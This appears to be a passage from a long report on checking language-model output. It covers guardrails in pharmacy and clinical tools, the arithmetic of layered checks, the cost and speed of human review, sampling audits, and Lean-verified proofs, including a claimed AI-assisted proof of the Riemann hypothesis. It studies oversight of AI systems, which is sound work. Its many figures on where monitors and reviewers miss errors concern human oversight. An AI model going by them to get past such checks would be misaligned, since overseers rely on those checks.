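Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC's suggestions with those of other models on 1,200 prescriptions, counting errors that a pharmacist would have had to send back. Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, made 4.38 times as many of these errors as MEDIC, even when given ten examples. T5, an older model that the team had trained on 1.5 million directions, came closest to MEDIC. The table sets MEDIC's errors at 100. The paper gives the ratios for the first and last rows, and the middle row follows by subtraction.

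| Prescriptions | MEDIC's errors | T5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC made a suggestion (about 80%) | 100 | 58 |
| MEDIC stopped (about 20%) | 0 | 93 |
| All | 100 | 151 |

T5 made fewer errors than MEDIC on the cases where MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because its stop rules withheld suggestions on a fifth of the cases, which accounted for about three fifths of T5's errors. T5's confidence score was misleadingly high on these hard cases. Based on these figures, T5 with MEDIC's stop rules would have made 58 errors, fewer than either system made alone.

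The zero in the table makes MEDIC look better than it is, however. Technicians still have to type the directions for the cases it refuses, and the comparison doesn't count their mistakes.

The trial in the working pharmacy included pharmacists. Near-misses, the errors that pharmacists catch and send back, fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the previous system, which combined rules with older machine learning. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed.

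A near-miss also requires a pharmacist to notice the error:

$$\text{near-misses} = \text{errors made} \times \text{pharmacists' detection rate}$$

If pharmacists had come to trust the new system and their detection rate had dropped from 90% to 60%, near-misses would have fallen by a third even if the number of errors had stayed the same. The study contains no evidence that this happened. A second pharmacist could have ruled it out by rechecking a sample of approved prescriptions.

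MEDIC can also compare what the technician types with what the doctor wrote. It flagged 95.1% of 795 past errors, though Pais and colleagues acknowledge that it did not perform as well in use. The test included only errors, so it could not measure the false alarm rate.

The human check also improves the automatic checks. When technicians reject or heavily edit a suggestion, the case goes to specialists, who trace the cause and correct the catalogue or the training data. The same happens when a pharmacist sends back a direction that began as a MEDIC suggestion.

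### Newer ways of dividing the work

Developers now build such systems around much stronger models. In *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, Spencer (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find gaps in research on people in isolated places. The system extracted 19 mental states, such as boredom and crew cohesion, from the logs of a simulated Mars base in Utah. It then rated 28,541 abstracts on four questions, including whether researchers had found a sign of the state in the brain.

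Software compared the title of every paper the model cited with the abstracts the model had received. It accepted titles that matched when punctuation and capitals were ignored, or that had a similarity above 0.85. It flagged 3.6% of the citations. Spencer points out that this catches invented titles but not real papers whose findings the model misreports. Two people therefore rated a sample of 200 abstracts without seeing the model's ratings. They agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.82 to 0.95 on the four questions) but less with the model (only 0.56).

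Spencer then revised the prompts until agreement reached 0.74. If the final prompts were graded on the same 200 abstracts, agreement is probably lower on the other 28,000 or so. In this pipeline, the reviewers mainly tested the prompts. Spencer reports no human check of the individual ratings for the remaining abstracts, although an expert repeated the searches by hand wherever the system had found no supporting papers.

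Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, measured the effect of rule-based checks with and without referral to a clinician. Their system checks a model's clinical advice for correct format, completeness, proper use of tools and consistency, and checks whether the model has exceeded its authority. If the advice breaks a rule, the system prompts the model to repair it. If the repair fails, the system withholds the advice and refers the case to a clinician or, with referral switched off, lets the advice through.

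Without checks, 24.9% of outputs from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, broke a rule. The rules alone cut this to 2.4%, and the rules with a handoff cut it to 0.0%, across 2,935 scenarios drawn from hospital records. Without a handoff, 44% to 50% of outputs from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B still broke a rule, because the model often got the format wrong and the repair step needs a well-formed answer. With a handoff, the rate fell below 3%, but fewer than half of the model's answers reached the user.

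The violation rates are near zero largely because of how the team counted. It defined violations as breaches of the same rules that the system enforces, and it counted withheld outputs as safe. No clinician took over the withheld cases, so the team assumed, but did not test, that the human layer works.

An emergency doctor then reviewed 50 of the Llama 70B results without knowing the system's verdicts. Of 30 outputs that passed every rule, the doctor rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. One misread a laboratory result, and another missed an acute neurological problem. The true rate of potentially harmful outputs among those that pass could be anywhere from 7% to 34%, and this estimate relies on one doctor's judgment. The rules were never meant to assess medical reasoning, so these cases were not failures of the rules.

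*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes a method that divides the checking between a scientist and a computer. A language model proposes a mathematical model and a set of assumptions to answer a scientific question, and the scientist approves or rejects each one. The computer then confirms that the conclusions follow, using Lean, a language in which it can check every step of a proof. The method worked on all four test tasks with both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The person typically read about 30 lines, while the computer checked about 300.

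These two checks hardly overlap. Lean verifies the proof, so the scientist doesn't need to follow it. Only the scientist checks whether the assumptions are true of the world. This is efficient, but if the scientist approves a false assumption, no other check will catch it, and the system will produce a valid proof of a false result. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

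A system can also keep certain questions away from the model. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an AI agent for planning connections to power grids. When asked how much load one point on a standard test network could take, its model made up a figure of about 127 megawatts without running the calculation, while the verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The developers added a rule that recognises such questions and sends them straight to the calculation program, plus a scanner that looks for unsupported numbers in finished answers. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol, plans a similarly strict check on text from patients' notes. The software will discard any extract that doesn't appear word for word in the original.

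### The arithmetic of layers

The effect of joining two checks depends on how far their misses overlap. The numbers in this part are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of a model's claims are wrong, that a database check catches 70% of the errors, and that a reviewer who reads everything catches 60%. If the two miss errors independently, the share of claims that are still wrong afterwards is

$$e_{\text{left}} = e_0(1-d_1)(1-d_2) = 10\% \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 1.2\%$$

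Here *e*<sub>0</sub> is the base error rate, *d*<sub>1</sub> is the detection rate of the database check, and *d*<sub>2</sub> is the reviewer's detection rate *among the errors the database missed*. If the reviewer catches only 20% of those, the remaining error rate is 10% × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4%, twice as high.

The table follows 100 errors in 1,000 claims. The reviewer catches 60 of the errors in both versions, so testing the reviewer alone wouldn't show the difference.

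| | Independent misses: reviewer catches | Independent misses: reviewer misses | Overlapping misses: reviewer catches | Overlapping misses: reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database catches (70) | 42 | 28 | 54 | 16 |
| Database misses (30) | 18 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Total (100) | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In practice, the reviewer and the software are likely to catch and miss many of the same errors. Some errors are obvious to any check, and the reviewer may look things up in the same database that the software used. A "supported" label can also make the reviewer less careful about claims that the database got wrong. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a design for business software, recommends combining checks that miss different errors, such as a language-model judge and fixed rules tied to the source documents. That is sensible, but a designer can only guess at the overlap until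 someone records the verdicts of both checks on the same errors.

The routing rule matters at least as much. Suppose also that the database check wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, the reviewer wrongly rejects 5%, and all mistakes are independent. For 1,000 claims, the same two checks give very different results depending on the routing rule.

| Arrangement | Errors left | Correct claims rejected |
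|---|---|---|
| The system blocks whatever the database check flags | 30 | 90 |
| The reviewer reads everything, with no database check | 40 | 45 |
| The reviewer reads everything, and either check can reject a claim | 12 | About 130 |
| The reviewer reads only flagged claims and makes the decision | 58 | About 5 |

The last arrangement is common because it saves the reviewer's time, but it leaves more errors than either check alone. The reviewer never sees the 30 errors that the database check missed, and wrongly approves 28 of the 70 it caught. Showing the reviewer the conflicting database entry should help. If the reviewer then confirmed 90% of the flagged errors, 37 errors would remain, still more than the 30 left if the system blocked every flagged claim. But the reviewer also restores nearly all the correct claims that the database check had flagged.

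Small differences in these rates add up over a long document. If errors are independent, a report with 50 claims has a 55% chance of having no errors when 1.2% of claims are wrong, and a 30% chance when 2.4% are.

A system can remove most errors and still leave at least one in most documents. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, though in job applications rather than scientific text. Stricter instructions to the model cut fabrications per output by 86%, from 6.80 to 0.92, but half of the outputs still contained at least one. In another part of the experiment, a human reviewer fully cleaned only 14 of 58 outputs with fabrications and introduced one into an output that had been clean. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the subtler errors, such as a dropped qualification.

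### What a fair test would compare

To measure what a combination of checks adds, researchers have to test the model alone, with each check separately, and with all the checks together. Most studies leave out at least one of these tests. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviews 83 studies of language models in drug safety, most of which were proofs of concept, benchmark tests or analyses of old data.

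| Study | Model alone | One kind of check | Checks joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety pipeline | Yes, 210 outputs | Each layer tested separately, mostly on small samples | No |
| MEDIC | Other models, without its stop rules | No | Yes, compared with an older system |
| Clinical rules with handoff | Yes | Rules without a clinician | Rules with a handoff, but nobody took over the cases |
| GeneAgent | Yes | Database check | No human reviewer in the system |

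Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested people and a model separately and together. Six hospital pharmacists looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases. They found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), which found 51% by itself. The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the gain from working together may be due to chance.

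The average also doesn't show that pharmacists correctly identified fewer dosing problems with the model's help (43%) than alone (52%). Ong and colleagues point out that the model had learned from broad data, not only from curated drug information or the latest dosing guidelines. Its overall accuracy went from 51% to 49% when it was given retrieved documents, although the other models they tried improved. A fair test has to report each kind of error separately, or an operator could add a check that makes the most dangerous kind more common.

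An internal signal, an external check and a human reviewer can each be on or off, which gives eight conditions. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has language models write encyclopedia articles, tested all eight combinations of three settings that control how the model writes, using 500 articles. One setup raised precision by only 1.6 percentage points and cost about a third more, so the team decided against it. Developers of hybrid guardrails could weigh the accuracy each check adds against its cost in the same way.

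The design also measures overlap directly. If *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> are the error rates with each check alone, then independent misses predict that the rate with both will be

$$e_{AB} = \frac{e_A \times e_B}{e_0}$$

In the illustrative case, that is 3% × 4% / 10% = 1.2%. An observed rate of 2.4% would show that the checks share many of their misses, and the developers could look for a different second check instead of improving the current one.

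Researchers have to judge answers against a standard from outside the system. If they count errors with the same database or rules that the guardrail uses, the guardrail will look nearly perfect, as the clinical rules did. They also have to track each withheld output until somebody has dealt with it. Otherwise a system can improve its score by refusing difficult questions, and the errors people make on those questions won't be counted.

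Such a test needs many more items than most studies have used. Researchers would need about 1,900 independent claims in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between remaining error rates of 1.2% and 2.4%, and experts would have to establish the right answer for each claim. The number would be higher if errors clustered in the same documents. The test would also need several groups of reviewers, because a reviewer who judged the same claim in two conditions would remember it.

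## What does checking cost, and can it keep pace with what models write?

The best measurements of how long human checking takes come from systematic reviews, papers that gather all the research on a question by a fixed procedure. In a step called data extraction, review teams copy sample sizes, outcomes and other details from each study into tables. People checked each other's extractions long before language models existed, so researchers can compare human extraction with model extraction when a person checks both.

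### Minutes per study

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction with and without a model in six reviews already under way. One group of reviewers worked without a model. In the other group, versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024 extracted the data and a person verified them. Both groups covered the same 9,341 items from 63 studies. People working alone got 11.0% of the items wrong, and people checking the model got 9.0% wrong. The rates of major errors, which could lead to a false conclusion, were 2.7% and 2.5%, too close to tell apart.

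Using a large language model for data extraction saved a median of 41 minutes per study, according to Gartlehner's (2025) slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. The median time was 125 minutes without the model and 84 minutes with it. Studies had about 148 items on average, so people spent roughly 51 seconds per item without the model and 34 seconds with it. In one review, on nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the model seems to have slowed people down, from 60 minutes to 85. Reviewers who used the model missed fewer items (5.5% against 6.5%) but let through slightly more fabricated data (0.8% against 0.5%).

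The true error rates are probably higher in both groups. Adjudicators went back to the original papers only where the two groups disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake both groups made.

Smaller studies report savings of a quarter to two thirds. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised trial in which clinicians in Japan filled in forms about papers on mpox, with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, tried a custom chatbot on 20 studies. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* includes a pilot in which researchers extracted data from clinical trials with and without suggestions from a specialised model.

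| Study | Who checked | People alone | Model, then people | Wrong items, alone and with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Members of six review teams | 125 min per study | 84 min | 11.0% and 9.0% |
| Ishikane and colleagues | Four doctors and a pharmacist | 34.5 min per paper | 27.5 min | None found |
| Sercombe and colleagues | Human reviewers | 36 min per study | 13.4 min | Not reported |
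| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | Two medical researchers | 114 s per task | 83 s | 20% and 15% |

The trial in Japan covered only 20 tasks, and the saving it found could be due to chance. The trial may also understate what a model can do, because the system sent o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of the text, and the clinicians had to assess the paper and propose an action without help.

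Sercombe and colleagues report the largest saving, but they don't say how many errors remained after the 13 minutes of human review. Before that review, the chatbot agreed with the human extraction on about 90% of all items but only 77.5% of statistical results.

In these studies, people who checked a model's output were at least as accurate as people working alone, and usually faster, but most of the models are now old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol, plans the same comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 clinical trials. It will also test whether the model can find and correct its own extraction errors, which the protocol describes as unknown.

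People can save much more time by not reading everything. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* compares two groups of breast cancer patients. Five surgeons spent about 1,025 hours extracting data from 1,336 cases by hand, or 46 minutes per case. With a language model, two doctors spent 96 hours over 12 days on 1,734 cases, or about three minutes per case. Validation took two of those days. If the doctors worked the same hours every day, they spent about half a minute validating each case, which isn't long enough to reread a patient's record. They probably saved most of the time by not reading the records.

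### The price of an automatic check

Automatic fact-checking was much cheaper than human fact-checking in 2024. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, a program that splits an answer into single facts, searches Google for each one and has a language model judge whether the results support it. SAFE cost about 19 cents per answer, while crowd workers cost 4 dollars. An answer contained about 32 facts, so SAFE cost about 0.6 cents per fact and the workers about 12 cents. SAFE and the workers agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the team examined 100 of the disagreements, it sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the workers in 19. But the workers checked general knowledge, and a specialist in gene regulation would charge far more.

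*FactReview* reports more recent costs for checking scientific papers. Model calls cost $3.20 per paper, and the total averages $14.40 when the system also reruns an experiment. Master's and PhD students reviewing papers without help found 5.6 issues per paper in 96 minutes. With a FactReview report, they found 9.4 in 25 minutes. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the cost of a review falls from about $32 to $11.50, including model calls. The students still had to judge the findings themselves, and they rejected about 15% of those on points that human reviewers hadn't raised.

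Extraction by a model alone is cheaper still. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, it cost about $4.50, while the same work by people would have cost about $520 at the minimum wage. *ReviewPilot* (2026) reports that a single prompt can extract a paper's data for a cent or less, but only 53% to 56% of those entries were complete, correct and accompanied by an excerpt that software could find in the paper.

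Running a second model adds little cost. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* reports costs of $1.97 for one model and $1.25 for the other. At least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of 384 data fields, but that is an upper limit on the pair's accuracy, because someone has to work out which model is right whenever they differ. Neither was fully correct on the other 19 or so fields, and comparing their answers would not reveal an error if both gave the same wrong value.

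Computing is now so cheap that the reviewer's time limits how many reviews can be checked. *LUMEN* (2026), a system that automates an entire systematic review, takes 5 to 11 hours and costs a median of $22.65. One of its reviews included 46 studies and cost $19.51. Verifying the data in that review would take one person 64 hours at the 84 minutes per study that Gartlehner's reviewers needed, or 10 hours at Sercombe's 13 minutes. The software could produce a new review every night, but one person would need one to eight working days to check it.

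Even 64 hours is modest compared with the old cost of a systematic review, which Sercombe and colleagues put at about 140,000 dollars, citing a 2019 estimate. A team that uses models to write the same number of reviews as before can therefore afford to check them well, but it will fall behind if it uses the savings to write ten times as many.

Published speed-ups often leave out the time people spend checking the output. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports that an open model did in 20 hours what would take people an estimated 385 hours. But the 20 hours are machine time, and the paper concludes that the extracted data are close to usable under "moderate supervision". The 19-fold gain can't be read as a saving in labour until someone measures how much time that supervision takes.

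### Waiting for the check

Checking also delays the answer. When the second version of MedROAD, a medical record system with an assistant based on Claude, had to verify statements on the web before answering, hallucinations fell from about 10% to 3%, but answers took three to five times as long (*MedROAD V2*, 2026). Boulanger (2026) repeats this result in a paper on the next version, *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, but notes that V2's latency figures were design estimates. The slowdown may be an estimate too.

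The check would make a two-second answer take six to ten seconds, which hardly matters for a single question. For 1,000 answers produced one after another, it would add about one to two hours of machine time, while a person spending two minutes on each would need 33 hours. The delay is harder to accept in a long chain of steps. Kosmos, the research system that runs for up to 12 hours, would need 36 to 60 hours for its longest runs if every step took three to five times as long.

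Checking can also discard good explanations, as it did in MedROAD's third version. The system predicts whether heart patients in intensive care will deteriorate, and Claude writes a short explanation of each warning. A filter, which adds almost no delay, then looks for unsupported numbers and forbidden content, and replaces failed explanations with a fixed template. In a test on 180 explanations, the filter rejected seven, all of them wrongly. In four, it mistook "white" in "white blood cell count" for a description of the patient's race. The other three mentioned the next 12 hours, and the filter couldn't find the number 12 in the patient's data. Boulanger reports that the filter had never correctly rejected a real output, so its detection rate is unknown.

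### Pricing the flags

False alarms waste more time when a person has to resolve each one. RefChecker, the reference checker in the earlier base-rate example, would raise about 5,100 flags on 10,000 references. At two minutes per flag, a person would need 170 hours, more than four working weeks, to find 39 invented references, or over four hours for each. With a checker that flagged only 1% of good references, the person would need less than five hours in total, or about seven minutes for each invented reference.

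The two minutes are an assumption, but reviewers have worked at a similar speed on a comparable task. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one reviewer screened 1,131 papers at an average of 1.04 minutes each, and a team of assistants took 1.44 minutes per paper. These reviewers had the record in front of them, whereas someone resolving a flagged reference has to search for it, so two minutes may be too low for obscure works.

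The earlier estimate for arXiv was 12,500 false alarms a month, even with the better checker. At two minutes each, these would take about 417 hours a month to check, which is full-time work for two to three people.

People also start to ignore flags when too many of them are wrong. Boulanger cites studies in which clinicians overrode between about half and 96% of medication safety alerts. Grouping related alerts can help. MedROAD would have raised 21.2 alerts per patient per day if it had repeated the warning every five minutes, but only 2.1 when it combined warnings from the same episode. A reference checker could similarly combine the failures caused by one badly parsed PDF so that a person can resolve them together.

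### Who does the checking

These prices assume that someone qualified is available. Trained assistants can extract sample sizes, but only people with particular experience can spot some errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a model's advice in African primary care. The model expanded the abbreviation "FGC" in a patient's notes as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal. That level is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level, but a good doctor from a coastal city might have missed the mistake.

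A narrow research field can run out of reviewers quickly. If 20 people in the world know a certain family of enzymes well, each can spare two hours a month, and a claim takes ten minutes to check, then together they can check 240 claims a month, or about three Kosmos reports. Paying reviewers would help only if they gave up other work, since training another specialist takes years.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce the work of checking. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors edited and approved reports drafted by a model. The drafts were highly accurate, but the doctors still had to verify everything because they were the reports' authors of record. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". The doctors could save time by reading selectively only if their profession accepted that they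 were not personally vouching for every line.

Scientific authors have much the same responsibility. According to the protocol for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 study, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for evidence reviews hold researchers responsible for their final output, whatever tools they used. If authors skip the check, the work passes to peer reviewers, editors and arXiv's moderators, who gained nothing from the time the authors saved. This is the main argument for penalties like arXiv's one-year ban. Authors can generally check their own references with less effort than others can, because they should already have the papers at hand.

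Automation can also replace one scarce skill with others that a small laboratory may lack. Gartlehner concludes that a model could take over the first extraction if the team has someone experienced in writing prompts, and setting up the system in the Japanese trial requires programming skills.

### Auditing a sample

When people can't read everything, they can still audit a random sample. The equation behind the earlier audit of 30 trial summaries, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, has a handy shortcut for larger samples. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the highest plausible error rate after *n* items without an error is

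$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 300 items contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 1.6% with one error in the sample and about 2.1% with two.

The size of the sample doesn't depend on how much the model has written. At two minutes per item, an audit of 300 items takes ten hours, whether they come from ten thousand claims or ten million. Sampling is therefore the one kind of human check that need not take longer as the volume of text grows.

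The rule also assumes that the auditor spots every error in the sample. If the auditor's detection rate is *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). The primary care doctors who missed two thirds of a model's faulty drafts had a detection rate of one third. An auditor with that rate who found no errors in 300 items could conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and would need to find none in 900 items to lower the limit to 1%.

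An overall rate can also hide poor performance on particular kinds of data. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study from health economics, 25% of the cost data an AI tool extracted was incorrect, compared with 9% of the data on patients' characteristics. In the metabolic study, average accuracy was 92%, but it was only 57.6% for the time between a patient's infection and the study. An auditor should therefore sample each kind of data separately. With ten kinds and 300 items of each, the audit takes 100 hours instead of ten. A smaller pilot sample can show which kinds have so many errors that a person should check every item.

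### Rare but grave errors

Even when the error rate is low, one of the remaining errors could kill a patient or ruin an expensive trial. Suppose that 1% of claims contain a mistake that costs 100 dollars to fix, and that one claim in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs a million dollars. Averaged over all claims, the common mistakes cost 1 dollar per claim and the rare ones cost 100 dollars per claim. An audit that counts errors without weighting them by cost would report almost only the common mistakes.

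A sample of 300 claims would probably miss a rare kind of error. If the error occurs once in 10,000 claims, the sample has only a 3% chance of including one. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to check 30,000 claims and find no such error to put its rate below one in 10,000. That would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per claim, and a million claims could still contain up to 100 such errors.

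Average error rates don't show how serious each error is. In African primary care, evaluators judged that 99% of the model's 1,469 responses put its advice in the right order of priority, and they found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%). One of those told the clinician there were no signs of dehydration, although the notes didn't record whether anyone had looked. That could be dangerous for a child with severe diarrhoea, but it counts the same in the 3.4% as a misread abbreviation.

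Operators can protect against such errors by deciding beforehand which claims could do the most harm and checking all of them, as the routing rule does when it takes harm into account. Software can easily recognise drug names and doses, so a hard guardrail can cover every one. Operators can also plant grave errors to test whether reviewers catch them, instead of waiting for real ones. Neither method helps with a dangerous mistake that nobody thought to list.

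### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking a proof in the language Lean can replace reading it line by line, however long it is. The author has to spell out each definition and inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author.

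On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 1,800 hours a year, would take about 26 years. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading that version at the same speed would take more than five weeks.

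People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*), which is the sum of 1/*n*<sup>*s*</sup> over all positive whole numbers *n* when the real part of *s* is above 1, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. It states that

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \ \Longrightarrow \ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

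If someone accidentally restricted the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis to values of *s* with a real part above 1, the statement would be trivially true, because the zeta function is never zero there. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, including that of the zeta function. Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, and someone has to confirm that the author added none of their own. This is a small job, and it doesn't get bigger as the proof gets longer.

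Most scientific claims can't be checked this way, because their truth depends on observations as well as definitions. In the toxicology example, Lean could confirm that 5,000 mg divided by 50 is 100 mg, but not that the rats stayed healthy or that 50 was the right safety factor. A formal proof also wouldn't have revealed that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of its mice, since the calculation could be valid even with the wrong data.

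Software can still take over the parts of an empirical claim that are pure calculation, such as percentages and totals. This would relieve reviewers of some dull work but leave most errors for them to find. When Gartlehner's reviewers checked Claude's extractions, incorrect calculations affected 0.7% of the items and made up less than a tenth of the errors, while missed data affected 5.5% of the items.
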